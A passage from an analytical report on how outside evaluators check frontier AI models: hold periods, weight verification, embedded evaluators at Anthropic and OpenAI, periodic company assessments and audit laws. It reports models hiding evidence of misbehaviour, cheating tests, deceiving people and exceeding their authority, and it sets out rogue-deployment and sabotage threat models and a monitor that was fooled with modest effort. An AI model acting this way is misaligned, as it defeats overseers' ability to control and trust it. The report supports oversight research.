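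METR's access was also fairly shallow. It could send prompts and read the model's replies and reasoning, but it couldn't inspect the calculations inside the model. This counts as "black-box" access in the classification Charnock and colleagues use. Deeper access would let evaluators retrain the model on their own data to bring out hidden abilities, or look for internal signs of deception. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could offer much of this through a controlled interface, or on site, without handing over the weights. Such work is more worthwhile on a frozen model, because evaluators who analyze the internals of one checkpoint might have to redo the analysis for the next.

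OpenAI had the legal right to block METR from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. If a hold period is to support public claims, evaluators will need a right to publish what they find.

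OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports state the claim a test was designed to support and the evidence that the result is valid. METR's report is good by that standard because readers can see exactly why its figures are unreliable. Reporting only the 11.3-hour figure would have been much more misleading.

### A limited preview as a partial hold

A developer can also release a finished model to a few users while testing continues. At the US government's request, OpenAI began with a limited release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June 2026, and it shared the list of participants with the government. OpenAI said it would keep testing during the preview and publish an updated system card at general release, which followed on 9 July.

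A limited preview makes a hold less of a burden for the developer, because partners can use the model and report problems in the meantime. Evaluators can examine the whole product with its filters switched on. A preview also limits the damage from a fault that everyone has missed. If a fault harms one user in 10,000 each week, over two weeks it would harm about 20,000 people among 100 million users, but probably nobody among 1,000 preview users.

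By the same arithmetic, the preview would probably not reveal the fault. Trusted partners also have little reason to attack the model, so evaluators have to do it. A preview is a good time for outside testing, but the partners' use of the model is a poor substitute for that testing.

OpenAI can look for common faults before anyone uses the model. It took past conversations between users and GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the new replies automatically. It estimated, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. When OpenAI tried the method on GPT-5.5, the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2. But OpenAI left out conversations with images or audio, and because the rest were with an older model, they can't show what people will attempt once a model has new abilities. Preview users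 may try some of those things.

A preview works as a hold only if the weights stay the same. In the card's introduction, OpenAI promised continued testing but didn't promise to keep the weights fixed. It also planned to fix weaknesses in the safeguards as testers reported them. The preview lasted fewer than ten business days, less than half the period in the European Code's example.

The Code's examples of safety measures include staged access, in which vetted users get the model first and access widens as monitoring results come in. But signatories must complete their full assessment before putting a model on the market. If a preview for business partners in Europe counts as putting it on the market, the outside tests would have to come before the preview.

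### Proving that the tested weights are the ones in use

All of this assumes that the developer serves the weights that evaluators tested. METR accessed GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's interface, so it relied on OpenAI to identify the checkpoint correctly. There is no sign that OpenAI misidentified it, but a public assurance would be stronger if outsiders could verify it.

The easiest check uses a hash, the fingerprint that annawang proposed for registering checkpoints. If the developer publishes the hash of the tested weights, anyone who can read the served weights can compute their hash and compare the two. A machine that processes one gigabyte per second needs about 17 minutes for a terabyte of weights. But a published hash alone doesn't show which model customers get, because a developer could publish the hash of one checkpoint and serve another. Developers may also compress a model to run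 it more cheaply, which changes the hash, so they would have to register each served copy and have evaluators test the one that customers get.

Someone therefore has to inspect the servers. A draft of the EU's rules for the Commission's own evaluations would allow this, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group that supports the change. The AI Act mentions access through programming interfaces and further technical means such as source code. The draft adds model weights, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access the company gives its own employees. An inspector with these powers could pick a server at random and compute the hash there, but the result would apply only to that server on that day.

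Specialised hardware can provide the same check continuously. Some processors compute a hash of the program and data they load, then sign it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. An evaluator who checks the signature learns that a genuine chip loaded the registered weights, provided the manufacturer is trustworthy and nobody has broken into the chip. The check has to cover ordinary customer connections, or a developer could install the hardware on a few servers and show evaluators only those. Adapting a large service to run this way takes considerable engineering. Some developers may do part of this work anyway, because the European Commission's Code lists such hardware, where appropriate, as protection for unreleased weights.

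Cryptography can remove the need to trust the hardware. In a zero-knowledge proof of inference, the developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works much like a hash. For a given prompt and reply, the developer then computes a proof that the committed weights produced the reply. Anyone can verify the proof without seeing the weights. Producing the proof takes far more computation than generating the reply, so it is impractical to prove every answer from a large model. Charnock and colleagues judge that such privacy-preserving tools must become more efficient and easier to operate before developers can use them reliably at scale.

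Spot checks would reduce the number of proofs needed. The developer would log a fingerprint of every prompt and reply, and an auditor would later pick some at random and demand proof that the replies came from the registered weights. If 1% of replies came from unregistered weights, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

An evaluator with no special access can still compare the tested checkpoint's replies with those of the launched model. It records the checkpoint's answers to a set of secret prompts, with random sampling turned off, and sends the same prompts from an ordinary account after launch. If two versions would answer 2% of such prompts differently, 200 prompts have a 98% chance of revealing a difference. A mismatch gives the evaluator grounds to ask for an explanation, but it doesn't prove that the developer swapped the weights, because a new system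 prompt or tiny rounding differences between servers can also change a reply.

None of these checks is standard practice among leading developers. They don't attach a hash to each version they serve, so customers can't match a system card to the model behind a product name. The problem is much smaller for models with public weights, since anyone can download and hash the file. Developers of closed models could at least register hashes with an auditor now. They could also keep the tested checkpoint available after replacing it. Charnock and colleagues point out that this would let others repeat the tests and make it harder for a company to publicise only its best runs.

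### Risks that arise before the hold begins

The main objection to a hold period is that a model can do harm before it is finished. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company published the model's system card. A hold that starts when the company chooses the final model covers none of that time. It may even lengthen the period in which a powerful model is used inside the company, or could be stolen, while the public has no access to it.

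METR raises a related problem in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared these incidents. But if a later model showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that the model had learned to evade the monitoring. METR thinks a traditional pre-release evaluation could not check for this, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

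Supporters of a hold can accept all this, because the hold is meant to support a claim about the product the public receives. In addition to the final test, the European Code requires signatories to run lighter evaluations during development, at points they define by time, computing power or stage of training. These evaluations can be automated and don't have to involve outsiders or meet the standards for the full assessment, so they offer the public much weaker assurance.

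A developer could also hold each checkpoint for testing before staff may use it, as annawang proposes. This would cover much of the gap, but every version in serious internal use would need its own freeze. It would still miss harm during training, when the weights are changing and there is no finished model to hold.

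## The case for bringing evaluators inside the company early

A hold period covers only a model that the developer has finished and intends to release. Evaluators inside the company can start while a model is still in training, and can examine models that are never released. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both promised to let such evaluators in.

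### What Amodei and Altman promised

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. As a first step, each company would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, meaning whether models pursue the aims their developers intend. It would examine how models are trained as well as the finished models. Amodei pointed to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff, and he committed Anthropic to this step whether or not its competitors followed.

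The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes a later passage in which Amodei calls the evaluators permanent and expects them to check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". Altman replied on X that he agreed. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt the approach too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed embedded evaluators as one of five principles for AI legislation.

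Both men were mainly concerned with checking how companies behave, but the same access could also help evaluators when a developer chooses its release candidate late.

### How early access could prepare evaluators for a late choice

Preparing tests on early candidates, which supporters of a hold also favour, can save evaluators a lot of time at the end. In the earlier invented example, a full outside evaluation took ten business days. Suppose six of those days go into writing tasks, connecting the model to tools and fixing faulty tests, and only four need the final model. If the developer chooses the final model five business days before launch, an embedded team that prepared on earlier candidates can finish one business day before launch, while a team that starts from nothing will still be preparing on launch day.

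Early access might have helped METR get a firm measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol. If an earlier checkpoint cheated in the same ways as the final one, evaluators with access to that earlier checkpoint could have closed the loopholes in their tests before the final one existed.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its team understand how the system was built. The team later attacked the released version. OpenAI calls this early access and doesn't mention embedding, so a developer may be able to give evaluators this understanding without embedding them.

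Comparing checkpoints is harder from outside the company. Suppose a model deceives users in 1% of test conversations at three successive checkpoints and in 4% at the next. An evaluator who has followed the training can ask the developer what it changed between the last two checkpoints and whether it can undo the change. An evaluator who receives only the last checkpoint sees the 4% rate but doesn't know that it has risen.

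An embedded evaluator might also hear about late changes whose effects no test has yet detected. Before OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update, an evaluator inside the company could have learned of the new reward signal and the testers' unease, and written a test for flattery. This might not have helped, since OpenAI's own staff had the same information and released the model anyway. But an outsider who received only the finished update would have had to discover the problem without those warnings.

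The strongest reason for embedding evaluators early may be that some powerful models are never released. A company can use a model in its own research for months and then decide not to sell it, in which case a hold before release would never begin.

### The terms at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026. According to the Singapore broadcaster CNA, six METR staff have company hardware, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information, or the details of model architecture.

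Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes another term from Anthropic's announcement, which lets employees share information outside the excluded categories with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. This could matter a great deal when a candidate changes late, because an engineer who knows about the change can tell METR without asking for permission.

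Anthropic is developing three tiers for evaluators, and METR is so far the only organisation in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The middle tier provides more information and lets evaluators publish without approval, subject to redactions. The top tier has similar publication rights and adds employee-like access.

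SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It published a pilot review of the previous risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access after its review of the August one. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, on a partnership covering model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks of whether models behave as intended. CNA's report doesn't place Faculty in a tier, but Anthropic describes all its partnerships except the one with METR as early and more limited. Anthropic has also held talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July.

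Excluding model architecture probably does little harm to ordinary testing, since an evaluator can compare the behaviour of two checkpoints without knowing how the network is laid out. It could be a more serious obstacle for an evaluator who wants to examine the calculations inside the model.

### The terms at OpenAI

OpenAI tried embedding outside evaluators on a small scale before Altman made his pledge. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. CNA reports that the researchers could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that never left the premises.

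OpenAI was expanding the monitoring system while the researchers worked, so they assessed it as it stood on and before 21 July. Even inside the company, they needed a fixed version to test.

The agreements of 16 November are broader. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may be given access to resources including model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the researchers responsible, depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that it and other large technology companies signed in September.

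The four assessors have quite different tasks, according to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes:

| Assessor | Subject | Length | Access to models and checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months | Selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | None given | Relevant checkpoints from that run |
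| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after post-training | Six weeks | Selected public and unreleased models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | None given | "Deep access" to internal models, without further detail |

Apollo's team of six will examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developer, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. An evaluator can't settle the first or third claim by testing a finished model, because they concern what happened during training and internal use. Apollo will need records of both.

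METR can choose its own priorities and experiments within the one training run. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but they haven't settled its scope. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve models. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work.

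### Why critics say OpenAI's terms fall short

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she also points out that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

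These restrictions matter when a developer chooses its release candidate late. News that a team has retrained a candidate, or that the developer now favours a different one, would probably spread first through messages and casual conversation. An assessor who has access to checkpoints but not to these exchanges may keep testing a candidate that the developer has already dropped.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessment team, and that it can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these terms come from the published announcements. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed. METR had proposed access to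 code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

Tomek Korbak, one of three safety staff OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wants to abandon quietly. Mowshowitz welcomes the four assessments but notes that none of them examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, the first task on Amodei's list.

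OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of the most sensitive tools its researchers use.

This is a reasonable defence of starting with pilots, but it doesn't answer the criticism that evaluators get less access than employees. Anthropic's terms with METR also make it harder to argue that nobody knows how to offer more. However, OpenAI has been more specific in public about checkpoints. It has promised METR samples from a named kind of training run, while Anthropic's reported terms refer only to internal systems in general.

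### What METR learned about the speed of Anthropic's research

METR's review of 5 November 2026 is the best-known result of deep access so far. Anthropic plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August risk report, the company said it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold, which it had set itself. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that Anthropic invited METR to examine this claim.

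METR worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October. According to the passages Mowshowitz reproduces, it received benchmark scores for internal models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, staff surveys, and internal documents on research AI had done by itself. It also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics, and met often with two Anthropic employees who specialise in measuring the speedup.

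For its main calculation, METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising.

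METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain the speedup. Its best guess, though a very uncertain one, was that about 80% of the speedup came from Anthropic's use of AI in research. On a simple reading, if the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, the pace without AI would be about 1.2.

In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model gave much higher figures, estimating that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

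The index could exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks whose results are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

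The review shows what outsiders miss when they can study only released models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR had data on three unreleased models, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. Anthropic's card for Haiku 5.5 gave a speedup of 1.7, and METR attributes its higher figure of 1.9 to the newer models. Although 1.7 lies well inside METR's uncertainty interval, METR was able to report on models that had finished training only weeks earlier.

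METR also compared the public version of the August risk report with a private one and other confidential data. It judged that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Testing a released model could not have revealed this, however long the hold lasted.

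### Which reviews rested on embedded access

METR's November review was separate from the new embedded evaluator programme and began well before it, according to a statement by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that ETV Bharat reproduces. Supporters of embedding therefore can't claim the review as a product of the programme. METR investigated a single question at length, with unusually good access to data. The public summary of that access lists benchmark scores for the unreleased models but doesn't mention METR running the models, so METR appears to have relied on Anthropic's measurements.

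METR had more limited access for its earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. For the first, METR (2025) worked from an unredacted copy of the report, an internal critique by an Anthropic team, written answers and interviews with key employees. For a later one, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had received some of the confidential evidence through other collaborations.

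Two short exercises came closer to embedding. One was the summer pilot at OpenAI. In the other, which METR lists for March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents. Both tested monitoring systems, which a company keeps in use from one model to the next, so an evaluator can spend three weeks on one without worrying that the company will replace it partway through.

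As of 5 November, METR's list of publications included no test of a release candidate by the team that Anthropic embedded in October. METR's report on Claude Opus 5.5 was an ordinary pre-release evaluation, published three weeks before Anthropic announced the arrangement. The argument that embedding evaluators helps when a company chooses its release candidate late therefore rests on reasoning about what the access should make possible. The evidence so far shows only that deep access helps with other questions.

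### Whether six people can cover a large developer

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag that six people can't audit a leading AI developer. He thinks Anthropic's comparison with banking works against it, because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. A small team with access to everything an employee can see will struggle to read it all while designing its own tests, and some things will go unreviewed.

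The evidence mostly supports him. METR needed 11 weeks to study one question about Anthropic, even with substantial help from the company's staff. The three outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had six days on site at OpenAI and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned that these agents had significantly worse judgment than human researchers.

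Other security specialists in the same article are more positive. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for. Even a small team can be effective if it chooses what to examine and the company can't predict its choices. Suppose evaluators check one in ten of a developer's safety decisions at random. If the developer breaks a rule in 20 decisions, the evaluators have about an 88% chance of catching at least one.

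If the developer breaks the rule only once, the chance that sampling detects it falls to 10%. Replacing a release candidate at the last moment is a single event, so evaluators who rely on sampling will usually miss it unless the developer tells them.

### Whether evaluators would learn of the final choice in time

In the terms reported so far, neither company promises to give embedded evaluators every release candidate, tell them when it makes its final choice, or give them a say in the launch date.

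At Anthropic, METR can probably find out which checkpoint the company is most likely to release. The company's risk teams have to know which model they are assessing, METR has roughly the same access as those teams, and employees are free to talk. But METR would also share the teams' deadlines. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview before wide internal use, for example, lasted only 24 hours. If the company's own experts get two days with the final weights, METR will get two days too.

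OpenAI's assessors are further from the release decision. Apollo receives selected checkpoints, but the reported terms don't require OpenAI to include the one it expects to release. METR's checkpoints come from one reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI may train the model further before releasing it as a product. The most relevant plan is a second assessment by Transluce, which it and OpenAI hope to carry out over about eight weeks in early 2027. Transluce would then receive information on how test results inform release decisions. This might help it predict which candidate OpenAI will choose, but it isn't a promise to tell Transluce once OpenAI has chosen.

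Amodei wants companies to take adequate time over safety, and he wants evaluators to confirm that they have. An evaluator could therefore report that a company rushed a launch. The threat of such a report might persuade a company to wait, but the evaluator could not stop the release.

A developer could fix most of this by adding a few terms to its agreements. It could give embedded evaluators a current list of release candidates with its estimate of how likely each is to be released, tell them within a day of any change to the list, and guarantee them some time with the final weights. The first two would be easy to provide because the evaluators already work under confidentiality rules.

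The guaranteed time would be a short hold. In the example above, a prepared team still needs four business days with the final model, while a team that starts from nothing needs ten. Embedding evaluators can therefore shorten the hold, and a developer that refuses to delay a launch by two weeks might agree to four days.

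## The case for assessing the developer on a schedule instead of each release

Embedded evaluators can shorten the wait before a launch, but they still have to work to a date the developer sets. An outside assessor could instead examine each developer every few months, regardless of launches, along with whatever models that developer has at the time. This approach suits assessors who think the worst harm could come from models the public has never used.

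### Why the release date may be the wrong moment

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* set out this view in January 2025. It argues that a company can endanger the public merely by possessing a powerful AI model or using it internally. Manufacturers, by contrast, crash-test cars before selling them because the main danger is to customers. The paper compares powerful models with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which need strong security long before deployment.

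Thieves could steal the weights and use them to do harm. Employees could misuse a model in secret. Even during training, a model working as an agent inside the company could pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers. A test just before release is too late to prevent internal misuse or sabotage, and does little about theft. Withdrawing a model ends the risk from its users, but thieves could still steal the weights.

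METR called pre-release tests probably necessary but complained that developers and evaluators, itself included, had concentrated on them too much. It wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities at least before wide internal use, forecast what their next models would be able to do, and secure the weights before building stronger models.

Tying an assessment to a launch can also make the assessment worse. If a model can't go on sale without a risk report, everyone is under pressure to finish on time, and the easiest way is to do less work. Suppose the assessors find a problem that needs three more weeks of study. Those weeks would delay the product under a launch rule, whereas a quarterly rule would let the assessors report what they know and continue the work in the next quarter. A calendar date is a deadline too, but people can plan for it months ahead and no sales depend on it.

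But under a launch rule, the same pressure also gives the developer a strong reason to answer the assessors' questions quickly, because it can't sell its model until they finish. Assessors who work on a schedule need some other leverage, such as a legal duty for the developer to cooperate.

Requiring an assessment at each release may also encourage secrecy, since a model that is never released doesn't need one. According to Rodriguez, the three unreleased Anthropic models that METR studied in the autumn were better than any the public had seen.

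Regulators could require the assessment before internal use instead, similar to the hold on each checkpoint that annawang proposes. But this might make the rush worse, because the company's own researchers would be waiting for the model. Regulators would also struggle to define when internal use begins at a company that keeps training and replacing its internal versions.

### METR's assessment of four developers

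METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* announced a plan to assess each company periodically "as an entity" and combine the results into a picture of the whole industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers 16 February to 16 March. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and how hard it would be to stop.

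Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including their raw chains of thought. It also supplied confidential information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its research was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies had approved which confidential facts it could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which METR considers an improvement on some earlier agreements.

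METR divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, as a detective might. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises what it found:

- **Means:** METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks when progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary.
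- **Motive:** On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority in order to finish, or to appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.
- **Opportunity:** The companies' monitoring had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and an attacker could disable or fool it. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic did so with modest effort. If the monitors had also read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the attack almost immediately. This is reassuring because the best models at the time had to reason in writing to do hard tasks, so a monitor could read their plans.

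METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

This conclusion depends on how several companies monitor their agents, so a test of one release candidate could not have supported it. METR now considers periodic company assessments "much more promising" for judging misalignment than the usual assessment of a single model at its public release. METR is praising its own project, but its argument is sound for risks inside a company. The argument is much weaker for faults that only customers would encounter, such as a chatbot's tendency to flatter them.

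The pilot had serious limits as a form of public accountability. A company could withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information. If the company with the worst monitoring had done this, the published findings would have made the industry look better than it was. METR offered this option partly to protect its working relationships with the companies. For the same reason, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Readers therefore can't tell from the summary which of the four had the weakest safeguards.

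METR had tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026, and METR now lists another risk assessment exercise for August to October.

### A report without a launch deadline can still be weak

Anthropic has begun publishing periodic risk reports. In February 2026 it argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its main reason was that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. METR published its review of this argument on 8 May.

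Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so they could no longer measure its capability. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why this was weak evidence. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%.

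Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but pointed out that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. Rechecking only the worrying answers can also only make the result lower.

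METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. If models ran all the experiments while people chose the overall direction, progress could still become dangerously fast. This objection looks stronger since METR's November review, which found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Anthropic told METR that the speedup came mainly from AI assisting people, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

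METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because of evidence from outside the report. METR had tested the model itself, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of it automating an important field of research. Much of this evidence existed only because Anthropic had released the model, so assessors of a secret model would not have it.

The review took nine weeks from its official start on 6 March. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and it expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it made no redactions.

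Nine weeks is a reasonable time for careful work when no launch depends on it, but Anthropic's staff had already been using a stronger model, Mythos Preview, for ten days when the review began. METR notes that its conclusions don't apply to that model. By the time the public could read that Opus 4.6 posed little risk of this kind, Mythos Preview was the greater concern.

### Auditing whole organisations

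Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies because people can draw wrong conclusions about the rest of a company from a sound finding about one part. They call this an abstraction error. For example, a company might protect its public interface well but leave its stored weights exposed, and a thief who took the weights could run the model without the filters. Auditors should therefore study the company's computing hardware and how it makes decisions, as well as its models. Records of how the company uses its hardware could reveal a large unannounced training run.

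Their four assurance levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

| Level | Length and access | What auditors could detect | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks on one system, mostly through the developer's interface | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Achievable already |
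| 2: moderate | At least several months, with internal records and interviews across the company | Careless practice and selective reporting of favourable results | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3: high | Several years, with full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception by the company | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

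Level 1 is much like a good pre-release test. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI in general, with level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. After a level 1 audit, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. After a level 2 audit, they might confirm that the company followed its own release procedure. That would be especially useful when a developer changes candidates late, because it would show whether the final candidate went through the same checks as the others.

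Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and continuous automated monitoring of things that change fast, such as the behaviour of the public interface. New releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews. Each finding would lapse when the conditions it rests on no longer applied. A release would therefore be one of several events that could make an earlier finding out of date.

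### Laws and bills that require audits

Some lawmakers have chosen scheduled audits. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. California's measures first addressed who should do the auditing. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency.

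In Congress, the Great American AI Act of June 2026 proposed auditing OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the bill would also have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act of 23 July as a separate bill drawn from a larger one. Its duties would depend on the developer's size. They include independent audits, incident reports and "ongoing assessments", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An independent organisation would have to decide whether a company's safety protocols were rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk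 at an acceptable level. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the audits but hasn't endorsed the whole bill.

The government would license competing organisations to do this work and could revoke the licences of those that did it poorly. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent. Such powers matter more for scheduled audits than for a hold before release, because if auditors find a gap in March and nobody can order a repair, the company can launch a new model in April with the gap still open.

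Auditors who find no gaps in a company's protocols in the spring still can't know whether the release candidate the company picks in the autumn will meet them.

### When a new model needs a fresh look

The main objection to a schedule is that a developer can train and release a model between assessments. An annual assessor could have missed most of OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o, and would probably have missed the short-lived version that flattered users.

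Findings also age before they are published. METR published its four-company report on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment period ended. If it repeated the assessment every six months with the same delay, its latest published findings would be between two and eight months old. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, describe the same problem with their international report on AI safety. They published an update in the same year because leading scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, had risen from about 5% to about 25%.

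A finding can quickly become doubtful. In August, Anthropic claimed it hadn't reached its threshold of two years' progress in one year. After METR's later investigation, METR's Ajeya Cotra said it looked to her as if Anthropic had already crossed that threshold, Mowshowitz reports. If she is right, the August claim was either wrong when Anthropic made it or stopped being true within about three months.

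Supporters of a schedule accept using an earlier model as evidence about later ones. This is reasonable if abilities improve gradually and the company's safeguards are stronger than its current models require. With an assessment every six months, the safeguards should be good enough for any model the company might plausibly train before the next assessment. Faster progress uses up this margin sooner. If the pace has doubled, six months now bring as much improvement as a year did before.

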